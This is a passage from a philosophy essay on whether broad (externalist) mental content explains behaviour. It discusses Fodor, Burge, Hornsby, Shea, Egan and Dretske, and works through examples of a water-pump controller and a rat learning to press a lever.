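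Baker's claim that there is no conceptual connection is also only partly right. Once we know that the stone is nephrite, it follows from the content of A's belief that the belief is true and her answer correct. Only the rule that a correct answer earns a prize is contingent, because it depends on the judges. Baker leaves it to Fodor's defenders to try to rewrite the condition so that it excludes mixed cases like this one. Her example succeeds against the condition as Fodor stated it.

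### Drinks on a spaceship

Gaukroger (2016), in *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour*, examines a case with a similar structure from Burge's 1989 article. Oscar and his twin are on a spaceship between the two planets. The ship carries equal quantities of H2O and XYZ. Chloe, who is serving the drinks, has followed both men's lives and knows where each grew up. Each man asks for "water". Although they are in the same place and make the same sounds, Chloe brings H2O to Oscar and XYZ to his twin. Burge concludes that, by Fodor's own test, the men's thoughts have different causal powers.

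Gaukroger replies that Chloe's beliefs came from watching where the men lived, not from the contents of their thoughts. If the men swapped places without her noticing while she was fetching the drinks, she would give Oscar the XYZ. Gaukroger adds that if Chloe hated people from Twin Earth and punched the twin for asking, we would have to say that getting people punched is a causal power of XYZ-thoughts, which is absurd.

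Burge's side could answer that the men's histories are not just evidence of what they are thinking. On an externalist view, having lived among lakes of H2O is part of what it is for Oscar's thoughts to be about water, so in learning about his past Chloe learned about part of his thought's content. This answer is reasonable, and it makes the punch less absurd, since people are sometimes attacked for where they come from. But it only concerns what Chloe does, and nothing in the case suggests that the content of Oscar's thought helps to move his lips when he asks for the drink. The original worry was about his movements, and neither the spaceship nor the quiz show removes it.

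### Holding the inside fixed

Gaukroger prefers a simpler test, which does not depend on how sciences classify things. We vary a person's relational properties while holding the intrinsic ones fixed, see whether behavior changes, and then do the reverse. In the usual thought experiments, varying only the relational properties does not change behavior. Oscar and his twin both drink, and Burge's patient complains to his doctor in both communities. But varying the intrinsic properties can change what people do. Gaukroger infers that the intrinsic properties have causal powers over behavior and the relational ones do not.

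The test does not apply to every kind of broad content. The philosopher Gareth Evans described two men with the same intrinsic mental states, each of whom thinks "my cat is in this room". They search different rooms. To compare them in the same context, we would have to put them in the same room, and then their thoughts would no longer be about different rooms. Gaukroger admits this limit but argues that it matters little because externalist theories usually tie content to a person's history, which stays the same when he moves.

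If a system computes locally, its duplicates behave alike when given the same input, whatever their histories. Comparing duplicates with different histories therefore gives no new evidence to someone who already accepts local computation. The comparison illustrates a consequence of that view, but it doesn't settle whether a property that makes no difference in such comparisons can still be a cause.

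Suppose a cat pushes a vase off a shelf, and in the next room a child drops an exact copy from the same height. Halfway to the floor, the two vases are in the same state, and they smash in the same way. Having been pushed by a cat makes no difference to what the first vase does from then on, but the push still caused it to smash. Likewise, Oscar's years of drinking water may be among the causes of his reaching for a glass, even if having that past makes no difference to what he does once his brain is in its present state. Gaukroger accepts that the outside world causes our mental states. Whether the content of a state can also be a cause, and not just the events that gave it that content, depends on what happens when a creature learns.

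### Relations that a system can register

Crawford agrees with Fodor that psychology should class Oscar and his twin together, but he bases this on a comparison of pairs of relational properties, not on the likeness of their brains. If an exact duplicate replaced the Sun, the Earth would move in the same ellipse, so being a planet of this particular star does not affect its path. But being a planet of some star does affect it, because without a star the Earth would drift away. Similarly, Roxanne, a fan of Elvis Presley, asks him for his autograph. She would also ask an exact double or a good enough impersonator, but not Elvis in disguise. So her behavior depends on whether the person she sees looks like Elvis, not on whether he is Elvis.

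Crawford suggests some rough laws about how people respond to liquids. People who see something that looks like water come to believe that it is called "water", and thirsty people who believe that a liquid is called "water" drink it. These laws involve a relation between people and what is in front of them, so they do not restrict psychology to what is in the head. They apply to both Oscars, and to two strangers with quite different brains. H2O comes in only when we apply the laws to a particular person and glass. The laws are less convincing for thoughts about absent things, such as a plan to visit a lake next summer, because nothing in view need look like water.

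Fodor's strongest claim, that causal powers supervene on local microstructure, therefore goes further than his arguments allow, but a narrower claim survives. A relation to the environment can change what a system does next only through something that reaches the system, which may be a force acting on it now, its present input, or a local state left by earlier inputs. Liquid at the sensor changes what the pump controller does, but it makes no difference whether the liquid is H2O or XYZ, because the sensor responds to both in the same way. A chemist with the right equipment could tell them apart and might refuse to drink one, but by then the difference would have affected her local state, and she and her twin would no longer be duplicates.

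## Does broad content explain actions and their success, not bodily movements?

One could resist the argument from duplicates by denying that duplicates behave alike. Their movements match, but Oscar drinks water while his twin drinks XYZ. If psychologists should describe behavior by its relations to things outside the body, the contents of the two men's thoughts may help explain the difference.

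Philosophers call this way of sorting behavior wide individuation. Two papers in the same 1986 volume defended explanations that appeal to things outside the body. Pettit's *Broad-Minded Explanation and Psychology* (1986) gave such explanations a name, and Hornsby's *Physicalist thinking and conceptions of behaviour* (1986) questioned the idea that behavior is bodily movement.

### Opening a drawer

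Hornsby criticized functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever inner state plays the right part in linking perception, other mental states and behavior. In his lecture notes *Is functionalism compatible with psychologism?*, Speaks (2004) reports her complaint that functionalists use "behavior" in an unusual sense. In the ordinary sense, skating on a pond is behavior, and that description mentions the pond. Functionalists leave out everything beyond the body and describe how it moves instead of what the person does.

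Speaks explains why a functionalist might want to do this. Suppose someone wants cookies and believes there are some in the drawer. They will end up eating cookies only if the belief is true. A theory that defines beliefs by their effects on behavior therefore needs an effect that doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, and an arm movement seems to be one.

Hornsby objected that common sense doesn't connect beliefs with movements described in this way. Most people know that someone who wants cookies and thinks they are in the drawer will tend to open the drawer, but hardly anyone could say what angles his elbow will pass through, and he could use either hand. So a functionalist who relies on everyday knowledge about the mind cannot use the narrow sense of "behavior". He would have to hope that scientific psychology will find laws connecting beliefs with movements. Hornsby thought this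 hope implausible, though Speaks doubts that her argument for this is convincing.

A functionalist could also describe the man's behavior conditionally, as doing something that will result in his eating cookies if there are cookies in the drawer. Hornsby rejected this proposal too, but Speaks says he isn't clear what her argument was. The proposal is a problem for wide individuation because it separates what duplicates share from what depends on their surroundings. Oscar and his twin each do something that will bring a liquid to their lips if the glass holds any, and what is in the glass determines which liquid.

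### If the cup had been elsewhere

Christopher Peacocke defended a more general version of the reply in "Externalist Explanation" (1993). Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, credits him with the idea that when a fact involves the environment, properties that involve the environment are good candidates to explain it.

Suppose a woman reaches for a cup. We could explain her arm's movement by listing the signals her brain sent to the muscles, but we might want to know why her hand went to the cup. If the cup had been a little to the left, or a jug had been in the way, her arm would have moved differently, but her hand would still have ended up at the cup. When we say that she saw the cup and wanted to drink from it, we explain what these cases have in common, whereas the list of signals covers only the movement she actually made.

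Shea illustrates Dennett's view of belief with a larger-scale example. Shea can arrange to meet a colleague at a café in Canberra in three months, and then predict where the colleague will be at 10 a.m. that day. In practice, nobody could predict this by tracking all the colleague's physical interactions until then. The prediction is also about a place, and it is compatible with many different bodily movements.

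These examples are good evidence that wide descriptions pick out patterns we would miss if we looked only at movements. They are weaker evidence about broad content, because the comparison doesn't hold the woman's local state fixed. When the cup moves, the light reaching her eyes changes, and so does the state of her brain. Her duplicate on Twin Earth would also follow a cup to the left, so the pattern doesn't depend on whether the cup holds H2O or XYZ.

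*In Defence of Object-Dependent Thoughts* sets out a related objection by the philosopher Harold Noonan. It concerns object-dependent thoughts, which a person could not have if the object they are about did not exist. In the example, Ralph has a deluded duplicate, Twin Ralph. Twin Ralph reaches out, and his beliefs and desires give him enough reason to do so. Ralph, as his duplicate, has all the same beliefs and desires, so we can explain why Ralph reaches out without supposing that he also has an object-dependent thought.

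A defender of wide individuation can answer that the two men act differently, since Ralph takes hold of an object and Twin Ralph doesn't. But the beliefs and desires they share, together with the fact that the object is there, seem to explain this as well.

### Does the description already contain the content?

Some wide descriptions, such as "drilling for water", are about a person's purpose. These already contain the content that is supposed to explain them, and Fodor meant his no-conceptual-connection condition to exclude such explanations.

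Other wide descriptions are about a result. Whether "The probe drew up H2O" is true doesn't depend on what the register represents, so the description doesn't include the register's content. But the result can differ from what the register represents. After the overnight swap, the controller from Twin Earth draws up H2O, although on the teleological view its register still represents XYZ. The probe's movement and the liquid in the pool together explain the result.

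Descriptions of purpose can still be useful. If we learn that a man is drilling for water and not for oil, we can predict where he will drill, when he will stop and what he will do with whatever comes up, and none of these predictions is true by definition. However, his twin will drill in the matching place, stop at the matching depth and use the XYZ in the same way, so the predictions don't depend on the part of the content of the man's desire that his twin lacks.

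### Why agents get what they want

Why an agent succeeds is a separate question from why she moved as she did. Suppose Ann wants cookies and believes that opening the drawer will get her some. Her belief and desire explain why she opens the drawer, and she would have opened it for the same reasons if it had been empty. To explain why she got the cookies, we also need the fact that her belief was true.

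On this account, whether a person's beliefs are true explains whether their actions succeed. Shea gives the example of a man who misses his train because he thinks it is not yet eight o'clock. If he is wrong by fifteen minutes, that explains why he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train has left. So the content of his mistake helps to explain how he fails.

Kim thought that psychologists could leave success aside and explain only basic actions. But psychologists also want to know why animals so often get what they need. A rat can find its way to food from many starting points, making different movements each time. A separate explanation of each movement would not show why they all end at the food.

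The account risks being empty. According to Shea, Papineau holds that the content of a belief is roughly the condition under which the behavior it prompts would satisfy the believer's desires. Speaks outlines a similar theory, based on Stalnaker's work, that ties belief to a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true. If content is something like this, it is nearly true by definition that people who act on true beliefs get what they want.

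Even so, it doesn't follow from the definition that there were cookies in the drawer, so Ann's true belief can still be part of an informative explanation of her success. But the definition doesn't explain why an agent keeps succeeding as her circumstances change. To explain that, we need to know how her inner states continue to match the world.

### Two pumps in six layouts

Suppose, for example, the engineers refit the pump so that its probe can reach either of two basins, A and B, only one of which holds water at a time. The liquid sensor is in B, so the register holds 1 if the water is in B and 0 if it is in A. When the tank runs low, the probe goes to B if the register holds 1 and to A if it holds 0.

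A second pump is the same except that the sensor's wire has come loose and is touching a battery, so the signal is always 1. The engineers try both pumps in six layouts. Each time, they wait for the register to settle before they let the tank run low. A pump succeeds if it draws up water.

| Layout | Water is in | Pump with working sensor | Pump with faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | register 1, goes to B, succeeds | register 1, goes to B, succeeds |
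| 2 | A | register 0, goes to A, succeeds | register 1, goes to B, fails |
| 3 | A | register 0, goes to A, succeeds | register 1, goes to B, fails |
| 4 | B | register 1, goes to B, succeeds | register 1, goes to B, succeeds |
| 5 | A | register 0, goes to A, succeeds | register 1, goes to B, fails |
| 6 | B | register 1, goes to B, succeeds | register 1, goes to B, succeeds |

The pump with the working sensor succeeds six times and the one with the faulty sensor succeeds three times. In layouts 1, 4 and 6, the two controllers are in the same state, receive the same signals and move their probes in the same way, and both pumps succeed. But if the water had been in A, the working pump would have gone to A and the faulty one would still have gone to B, so the faulty pump succeeded by luck. To explain why the working pump succeeds every time, we have to mention that its register varies with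 where the water is, which is a relation between something inside the controller and something outside it.

The pump succeeds only if the controller also uses the register in a way that fits how the register varies with the water's location. If someone rewired the working sensor so that it sent 0 for liquid and 1 for no liquid, the register would still vary perfectly with the location of the water, but the probe would go to the dry basin in all six layouts.

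A pump on Twin Earth with a working sensor would also succeed six times out of six, if success there means drawing up XYZ. So the case supports the claim that a relation to the environment explains success, but the relation need not be to H2O. The pump would succeed just as often if its register varied with the location of whatever liquid fills the basins.

### Shea's account of success

Shea's theory of content is based on patterns of success like this one. He thinks, though, that we can always give a complete causal account of a computation's steps without mentioning content. One of his examples is Moniac, a computer that used water in tanks to model the flow of money through the UK economy. The water levels stood for quantities such as national income and tax, but they affected one another only because of the physical properties of the water and the mechanism it flowed through. Shea thinks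 content becomes useful when we ask how a system manages to bring about results in its environment.

Not every result of a system's behavior calls for an explanation in terms of what the system represents. For example, where a spider ends up after a river sweeps it downstream does not. Shea calls the results that do call for such an explanation task functions. An outcome is a task function if it meets two conditions. The system produces it robustly, meaning in a range of circumstances and despite obstacles. And some process has stabilized it, so that the system produces it now partly because of what the same kind of outcome led to in the past. Natural selection, learning from feedback and an outcome's contribution to an organism's survival can all stabilize outcomes. Shea also counts deliberate design as a source of task functions.

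A system can perform a task function by relying on internal states that have a useful relation to its environment. The simplest relation is correlation, like the one between the working pump's register and the water. Another is a match in structure, as when symbols on a map are arranged like the places on the ground. Shea argues that content arises when a system uses such relations in its internal processing to perform its task.

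The pump seems to fit this account. The engineers designed it to draw up water, and it does so wherever the water is. It relies on the correlation between the register and the water in B, so a 1 in the register represents that there is water in B. The working pump's register is correct in all six layouts, and the pump succeeds in all six. If we read the faulty pump's register in the same way, it is correct in only the three layouts where that pump succeeds.

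Shea thinks that representations also help us predict how errors will spread. Suppose a visual system registers the color and motion of small patches, then combines this information to work out how whole surfaces are moving. A mistake about a patch's color is likely to cause a mistake about a surface's motion. If the processing runs in only one direction, a mistake about the surface won't cause a mistake about the patch. This is some evidence that the system represents patches and surfaces separately, because it would be harder to explain why errors spread in this order if content were only a convenient summary of the system's overall behavior.

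In a reply to critics of his book, Shea answers Robert Rupert, who thinks that cognitive scientists explain much more than success. Shea agrees, but argues that success and failure are what help us work out what representations are and how they get their contents. He adds that "success" is not praise, since stabbing someone in the heart can be successful behavior in the relevant sense.

He also discusses a frog whose brain an experimenter has destroyed. The frog can apparently still wipe irritants off various parts of its body, using different limbs. If it does this through a collection of direct reflexes, it achieves a robust outcome without representing anything. So a system's success in many circumstances isn't enough to show that it has content, and we also have to look at how it succeeds.

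The account is a limited answer to the argument from duplicates. Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states because he thinks their content may need a different theory, so the account does not directly apply to Oscar's thoughts about water. He also accepts that some simple systems have representations that add little to the explanation of behavior. The pump is probably one of these systems, since an engineer who had a wiring diagram and knew where the sensor was could explain all six successes.

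The swapped controllers raise a further problem, because the one from Twin Earth will find the water on Earth in all six layouts even though, on the teleological view, its register misrepresents the water in B as XYZ.

A defender could say that the controller's function is to collect XYZ, so it fails every time. Misrepresentation then goes with failure, as it should. But the same history now determines both what the register represents and what counts as success, so this match is not surprising. Supposing that the two liquids affect the machinery differently would not help, because the pumps are physically alike, and if XYZ corroded one, it would also corrode the other.

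### Narrow states plus the surroundings

Critics can grant that success depends on the environment and still deny that broad content explains it. They can divide the explanation into two parts. One describes the controller by its transition table, which is the same on both planets. The other describes where the sensor is, which basin is full and what liquid is in it. Together they entail that the working pump will draw up water in all six layouts, and neither mentions content.

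*It Is What You Think* reports that Colin McGinn proposed a similar division for people in 1991. He argued that content can affect the world only through the agent's motor system, which doesn't need a way to respond to the distant thing a concept is about. The laws of psychology can then treat the environmental side of content as a variable. For example, one law might be that a person who wants some kind of stuff and thinks it is in the glass in front of him will tend to drink from the glass. This law covers both Oscars, and we fill in "H2O" or "XYZ" depending on where each man lives.

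One reply is that the divided explanation does not really avoid broad content. Its second part includes the facts that make the register vary with the water, and on the causal-informational approach, a relation like this is most of what it takes for the register to be about water. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) argues along these lines. When we place a system in an environment, its parts acquire new relational properties, such as correlations with things around them. These are natural facts, and if content is constructed out of them, it is a real property of the system and not just a convenient way for us to talk about it.

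The critic can answer that the facts about correlation then do the explaining and the word "content" adds nothing. Shea would reject the demand that content be indispensable. He thinks it is enough if an explanation that cites content is better or clearer than one that does not. By this test, there is little reason to cite content for the pump, because the divided explanation takes only a few lines. There is much more reason to cite it for the colleague in Canberra, because nobody could write out the divided explanation of how she gets to the café.

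### Must a wide fact have a wide explanation?

Defenders of wide individuation usually infer that if the behavior psychologists explain is wide, the states that explain it must be wide too. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, denies that this follows. She was replying to Peacocke (1994), who argued that psychologists set out to explain facts about content, such as how a person comes to be in a particular mental state. Peacocke wrote that if computation involves only properties unrelated to content, there would be "a massive mismatch between means and ends".

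Egan's main example is David Marr's theory of vision. In this theory, the visual system builds structures that represent the depth and orientation of surfaces. Part of the system works out depth from the differences between the images in the two eyes, and Egan describes this part as a device that computes a mathematical function. In a world where light traveled along bent paths, the device would still compute the same function, but its output would no longer specify depth. So the description in terms of depth, unlike the mathematical one, applies to the device only in some environments.

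Egan thinks a theory of vision needs both descriptions. Without the interpretation in terms of depth, we would not know that the device had anything to do with seeing. Theorists usually assign broad contents for this purpose, because questions about vision are about the things around us. But these contents are not part of what makes the internal states the states they are. So someone who classifies psychological states narrowly doesn't have to find narrow descriptions of behavior for those states to explain.

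She supports this with an example adapted from Martin Davies. A "visex" is a component of one creature's visual system that computes depth. An "audex" is a physically identical component of another creature's auditory system, where it computes some property of sounds. Switching them would not change either creature's behavior, so Egan concludes that they are computationally the same mechanism. She thinks there is probably a real case like this. In Marr's theory, the filter that first processes the visual image computes a function that smooths out a curve, and the other senses probably use the same kind of device.

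Egan's general argument for narrow classification is that it lets a theory cover more cases. It also forces theorists to describe the environment separately. Physicists similarly treat the movement of a body on a slope as the result of several independent factors, so they can work out what would happen if one factor were different. Likewise, if we know the transition table and the layout of the basins, we can predict that the controller from Twin Earth will find water on Earth. We could not predict this from knowing only that its register represents XYZ.

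Peacocke allowed that narrow states, together with facts about the environment, might explain how an organism interacts with its surroundings. But he wanted an explanation of why the organism is in states that by their nature involve relations to the environment. Egan replied that scientists do not have to keep the everyday classifications they start with. She compared Peacocke's demand to asking physicists to preserve the categories of folk science.

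Peacocke's demand seems too strong. For example, we can explain why someone has a mosquito bite by saying that a mosquito bit her and describing how skin reacts, though the same reaction could occur without a mosquito. If this is a good explanation, a fact that involves the environment does not need to be explained entirely by states that involve the environment.

Egan and Shea both think that we can describe the steps of a computation without mentioning content, but that we need content to connect those steps with what the system does in the world. They disagree about what gives a system its content. Egan holds that theorists assign contents according to what they want to explain. The states of a visual system might vary with the stock market, but a theorist of vision can ignore that correlation. Shea holds that a system's task function and its relations to the environment determine its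 content, regardless of what anyone wants to explain. He also argues that the environment partly determines which internal states count as vehicles.

If Shea is right, the working pump's register would represent water in B even if nobody had ever asked how the pump finds it. On Egan's view, the register has this content only under an interpretation we choose because we want to know how the pump finds water. Either way, the register's relation to the water helps explain why the pump succeeds, but it does not help move the probe.

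## Can a system's learning history make content a cause of its behavior?

The engineers chose to connect this register to the probe because the register varied with the presence of water. Its relation to water therefore helps explain why it moves the probe at all, even though its being about water does not push the probe. Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) uses this idea to explain how reasons can be causes. He argued that learning can make such a connection in an animal without any engineer.

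*Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske as writing that if beliefs and desires were not causally relevant to behavior, he would "fail to see why it would be worth having them".

### What sets behavior off and what structures it

Bonnie's arm moves whether Clyde pushes it or an event in her own brain moves it, but only in the second case does she move her arm. Dretske concluded that behavior is a process in which an internal state, C, causes a bodily movement, M, rather than the movement itself. When a rat presses a lever, M is the movement of its paw, and the rat's behavior is C's causing M.

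A triggering cause is what set this process off on a particular occasion. A structuring cause explains why C leads to M, and not to some other movement or to none. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they make the cursor follow the mouse. Dretske (2010), in *Triggering and Structuring Causes*, still divides causal explanations this way.

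His other main example is a thermostat. When the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit that turns on the furnace. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect the strip to the furnace. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a house where the thermostat opens the garage door instead. A guest who understood every step from the strip to the door's motor would still wonder why anyone had connected them. The owner might have wanted to cool the house, or to let the dog out in warm weather.

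The engineer who designed the thermostat connected its strip to the furnace because the strip's curve varies with the temperature. But this explanation relies on what the engineer believed and wanted, so it cannot show how beliefs come to matter. Dretske needed a case in which a state became connected to a movement because of the state's relation to the world, without anyone planning it.

### From indication to meaning

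Dretske starts from a relation he calls indication. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. According to Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, a state C indicates a condition F if, given certain fixed background conditions,

P(F | C) = 1

C indicates F only if the probability of F given C is one. Lockery and Stich describe indication more loosely, as a strong correlation.

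A state that sometimes occurs without a condition F does not indicate F, so nothing can indicate F falsely. Beliefs can be false, so Dretske needed more than indication to explain what they represent. He said that an internal state C represents F if C has the function of indicating F, and that C acquires this function when learning recruits it to cause a movement M because it indicated F. C can then fail to indicate F and still represent it, just as a stuck fuel gauge still has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank.

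In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert describes someone who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. One of the person's internal states occurs when they see a cow, but also when they see certain horses, so it indicates only that a cow or a horse is present. Suppose the state comes to make the person fetch a milking stool because doing so worked out well when there was a cow. On Dretske's account, the state now represents cows, and the person makes a mistake when a horse sets it off.

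Desires also help explain behavior. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will not press it unless it is hungry. Dretske identified a basic desire for food with the tendency to connect an internal state to a movement when making the movement in that state brings food.

### A rat, a light and a lever

A simplified example shows how recruitment is supposed to work. A hungry rat is in a box with a lever, a light and a speaker. One brain state, L, occurs whenever the light is on, and another, T, occurs whenever the speaker plays a tone. Both states connect to the part of the brain that produces a lever press, but the connections start at a strength of 0, and at first the rat presses only by accident.

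The experimenter has arranged for a press to bring food only when the light is on. Each press that brings food adds 1 to the strength of the connection from any state present at that moment. Each press that brings no food subtracts 1, but the strength cannot fall below 0. At a strength of 3, the state can produce a press on its own.

| Trial | Light | Tone | Press | Food | Strength of L | Strength of T |
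|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | off | on | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | on | off | no | no | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | on | on | yes | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | off | on | yes | no | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | on | off | yes | yes | 3 | 0 |

When the light comes on in trial 7, L makes the rat press the lever, and the light is the triggering cause. To explain why L produces a press and T does not, we have to mention that L was correlated with the light and that pressing brought food only when the light was on. If the experimenter had made the food depend on the tone instead, the same lights, tones and presses would have left T with a strength of 3 and L with 0.

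Suppose a surgeon tosses a coin to decide whether to strengthen L or T in a second rat, and the result gives it the same connections as the trained rat. This rat also presses when the light comes on, through the same steps from eye to paw. But L's relation to the light does not help explain why L makes this rat press. On Dretske's account, L represents the light in the trained rat but not, so far, in the second.

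Lockery and Stich looked for evidence that real nervous systems learn in this way. In 1989, scientists knew little about how the brain learns from rewards for an animal's own movements, but they knew more about classical conditioning, in which a reinforcing event follows a stimulus whatever the animal does. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, and a shock to the tail makes this response much stronger. Experimenters paired activity in one of the siphon's sensory neurons with a shock to the tail. Afterwards, that neuron produced a stronger response in the gill, while a neuron not paired with the shock did not. The change took place at the connection between the sensory and motor neurons.

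This is good evidence that nervous systems can select one connection over others based on which events occurred together during training. The training strengthened an existing connection instead of creating a new one. Lockery and Stich argue that this doesn't matter for Dretske's account, as long as what the neuron indicates helps explain why its connection became stronger and another neuron's did not.

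### Is learning any less local?

The sea slug also shows a difficulty for Dretske's proposal. The connection changes in response to activity in the sensory neuron and a signal that the shock sets off. If an electrode had produced the same activity, with nothing touching the siphon, the connection would presumably have changed in the same way. If we count the strengths of the rat's connections as part of its present state, its learning is also a local computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection to Dretske is that even during learning, brain states respond only to one another's local features.

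Ludwig adds that there will be a neurophysiological explanation of why C causes M, as well as of why M occurred, and credits Kim with the general form of this problem. For the trained rat, such an explanation would list the occasions when signals from food reached the brain while L was active and how each changed a connection, without needing to mention the light.

But this explanation leaves out why the food signals kept arriving when L was active and not when only T was. This happened because L was correlated with the light and the experimenter had made the food depend on the light. So facts outside the rat's head help explain its wiring. The encyclopedia suggests that Dretske could appeal to this kind of dependence, though his account would then be only as plausible as the theory that causal relevance consists in such dependence.

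### Does the content come too late?

Ludwig points out that on Dretske's account, L represents the light only once learning has recruited it, and by then L already causes the rat to press. So L's representing the light cannot have made it a cause of pressing. L became a cause because it indicated the light during training, and that indication connects L to something outside the head but is not yet content.

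In reply, Dretske suggested that content helps to explain behavior by pointing to these earlier facts. We might compare this with saying that a man limps because he is a veteran. He became a veteran only when he left the army, after the injury that made him limp, but the explanation is still useful because we learn from it that his limp probably goes back to his service. Ludwig finds the reply implausible. He adds that even if it were right, it would not make reasons causally relevant to behavior, and we could simply mention what C used to indicate instead.

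We could avoid the problem by saying that L represents the light merely because it once indicated the light. But then, as Ludwig says, almost everything would have content, because anything that has lasted for a while has indicated something. Dretske needs recruitment to limit which states have content, but content that depends on recruitment comes too late to explain the wiring.

In *The structuring causes of behavior*, Hofmann and Schulte (2014) draw the same distinction between what a state means and the information it carried beforehand, and conclude that the information is the better candidate for a structuring cause. They then argue that the real structuring causes are facts about things occurring together, rather than the information itself.

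The table shows why this is plausible. L's connection became stronger because L was present in trials 1, 4 and 6, when the light was on and a press brought food. Suppose a car's headlights or a blow to the head could also have produced L, but neither ever did in the box. L would not have indicated the light in Dretske's strict sense, but the six trials would have gone the same way. So the rat's wiring seems to depend on what happened in those trials and not on any general relation between L and the light.

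Dretske could answer that we also want to know why L and the light occurred together so regularly. If L occurs only when the light is on, their pairing wasn't a coincidence, and we can expect further training to have the same result. Indication then has a role in the explanation, but only because it accounts for the events that changed the wiring. This doesn't show that the function L acquired afterwards had any effect.

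Hofmann and Schulte also object that Dretske has to divide meanings too finely. Ludwig's discussion suggests one way this could happen. If "L represents the light" means only that learning recruited L to cause some movement, it doesn't explain why L causes a press rather than, say, a pull on a chain. To explain the press, we would have to include pressing in L's meaning. But then a rat that had learned to press and a rat that had learned to pull a chain would have states with different meanings, though both learned to respond to the same light.

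### Which condition does the state represent?

Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske's account also makes the content of animals' states hard to settle. Monarch butterflies taste foul because they store a toxin from the plants they feed on, and birds learn to avoid them. In Lockery and Stich's example, which follows what biologists generally believed then, viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but don't taste foul, and birds that have eaten monarchs avoid viceroys too.

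Suppose a bird has an internal state that makes it avoid both monarchs and viceroys. The state might represent monarchs, or monarchs and viceroys, or only foul-tasting monarchs. Dretske's rule seems to pick out the foul-tasting monarchs, because they were the ones that led the bird to avoid butterflies. Lockery and Stich think this is too narrow. If a rat gets food only some of the times it presses while a light is on, we would say it has learned about the light, not just about the flashes that came with food.

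If we say instead that a state represents whatever sets it off, the bird's state represents both monarchs and viceroys, and it can never be mistaken. Human beliefs are more specific than either choice allows. A man can believe that there is beer in the fridge without believing that there is ale, and that his wife's ring contains a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is useful for explaining animal behavior but is not a good model of human belief. Even if they are right, an animal's relation to its surroundings during learning helps explain why one rat presses when the light comes on and its identical twin doesn't.

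### Why did it happen now?

Another objection is that Dretske explains a standing connection rather than why someone acted on a particular occasion. In one of his examples, a duke stands up because the queen has entered the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause. It produces a belief in the duke, and the structuring cause explains why this belief makes him stand. Dretske thought that when we ask for a person's reasons, we are always asking for a structuring cause.

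But we might also ask why the duke stood up at five past three rather than ten past. A good answer is that he came to believe then that the queen had entered. That answer mentions a belief and its content, but it explains the timing, not how his brain came to be organized.

*Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that the duke and the thermostat are not alike at all. In Dutch, the "because" in "the thermostat turned the furnace on because the temperature dropped" can be translated as *doordat*, which introduces causes but not reasons. For the duke, the right word is *aangezien*, which introduces reasons but not causes. The paper takes this as evidence that English speakers use one word for two different relations. The evidence is weak because Dutch also has *omdat*, which fits both sentences. A difference between words also doesn't show that reasons are not a kind of cause.

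Kim (1991), in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior*, describes Dretske as accepting Davidson's thesis that reasons rationalize behavior by causing it. This makes timing a more pressing problem, because when Lilian raises her hand to get the teacher's attention, the learning that connected her belief to this movement is already over. The encyclopedia's article on mental causation objects that we normally think people's beliefs matter at the moment they act. Kim's earlier argument that the immediate cause of behavior lies inside the organism supports this objection, since once Lilian's brain has its present wiring, her hand will go up regardless of how the wiring came about.

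The objection shows only that the past affects behavior through the present wiring, which Dretske accepts. The past can still be a cause, just as the cat that pushed the vase off the shelf was a cause of its smashing. But Dretske needs to give a reason to think that this indirect influence is all we mean when we say that Lilian raised her hand because of what she believed.

In *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), Carrie Figdor tries to show that content helps cause each particular act. She notes that Dretske explained why one type of state causes one type of movement, while his critics wanted to know how a state's content plays a causal role each time the state causes a movement. She argues that Dretske's own account can be extended to answer them. He refused to identify behavior with the movement it includes, and she treats mental states the same way. On one reading,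 a belief is a process that includes a neural event, just as raising a hand is a process that includes the hand's movement.

If this works, the content of Lilian's belief belongs to something that is present whenever the belief causes her to act. But we could then ask whether the larger process contributes anything beyond what its neural part does. The neural event would presumably be enough by itself to raise her hand, so we would face the original worry again. *Mental Contents in a World of Causes* also argues, against Dretske, that contents can be triggering causes.

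### Beliefs that lead to many actions

The rat's state leads to one movement, but most human beliefs aren't tied to a single movement. Ludwig's example is the belief that you have insulted me. If I am timid, I may do nothing. If I am easily angered, I may hit you, insult you back, or start planning your downfall. My reaction depends on what else I believe and want, and it may be different next week. So if learning gave the belief its content by connecting it to one kind of movement, the content would not explain most of what the belief leads me to do.

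Dretske could say that learning recruits a state for a role in combination with other states, not for a single movement. Ludwig doubts that learning from rewards can do this. The role would have to depend on what each state indicated about distant things, but a reward acts on the brain through nearby stimuli, which count as rewards whatever the states indicate. This seems too pessimistic about what learning can do. In the example above, the rat's brain responds only to local signals, yet it ends up wired to fit the light and the food because the experimenter paired them. But this shows only that the result of learning can fit the world. Dretske did not explain how a new combination of beliefs that has never been rewarded could produce a sensible action.

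### Instinct and Swampman

Some behavior does not depend on learning. A newborn animal may flinch from a looming shadow before it has had any chance to learn. Dretske wrote that facts about what internal states indicate can plausibly explain behavior only once an animal has a form of learning that uses those states. Rupert mentions that learning may also maintain a connection that was there from birth, which would extend Dretske's account a little but would not cover the first flinch.

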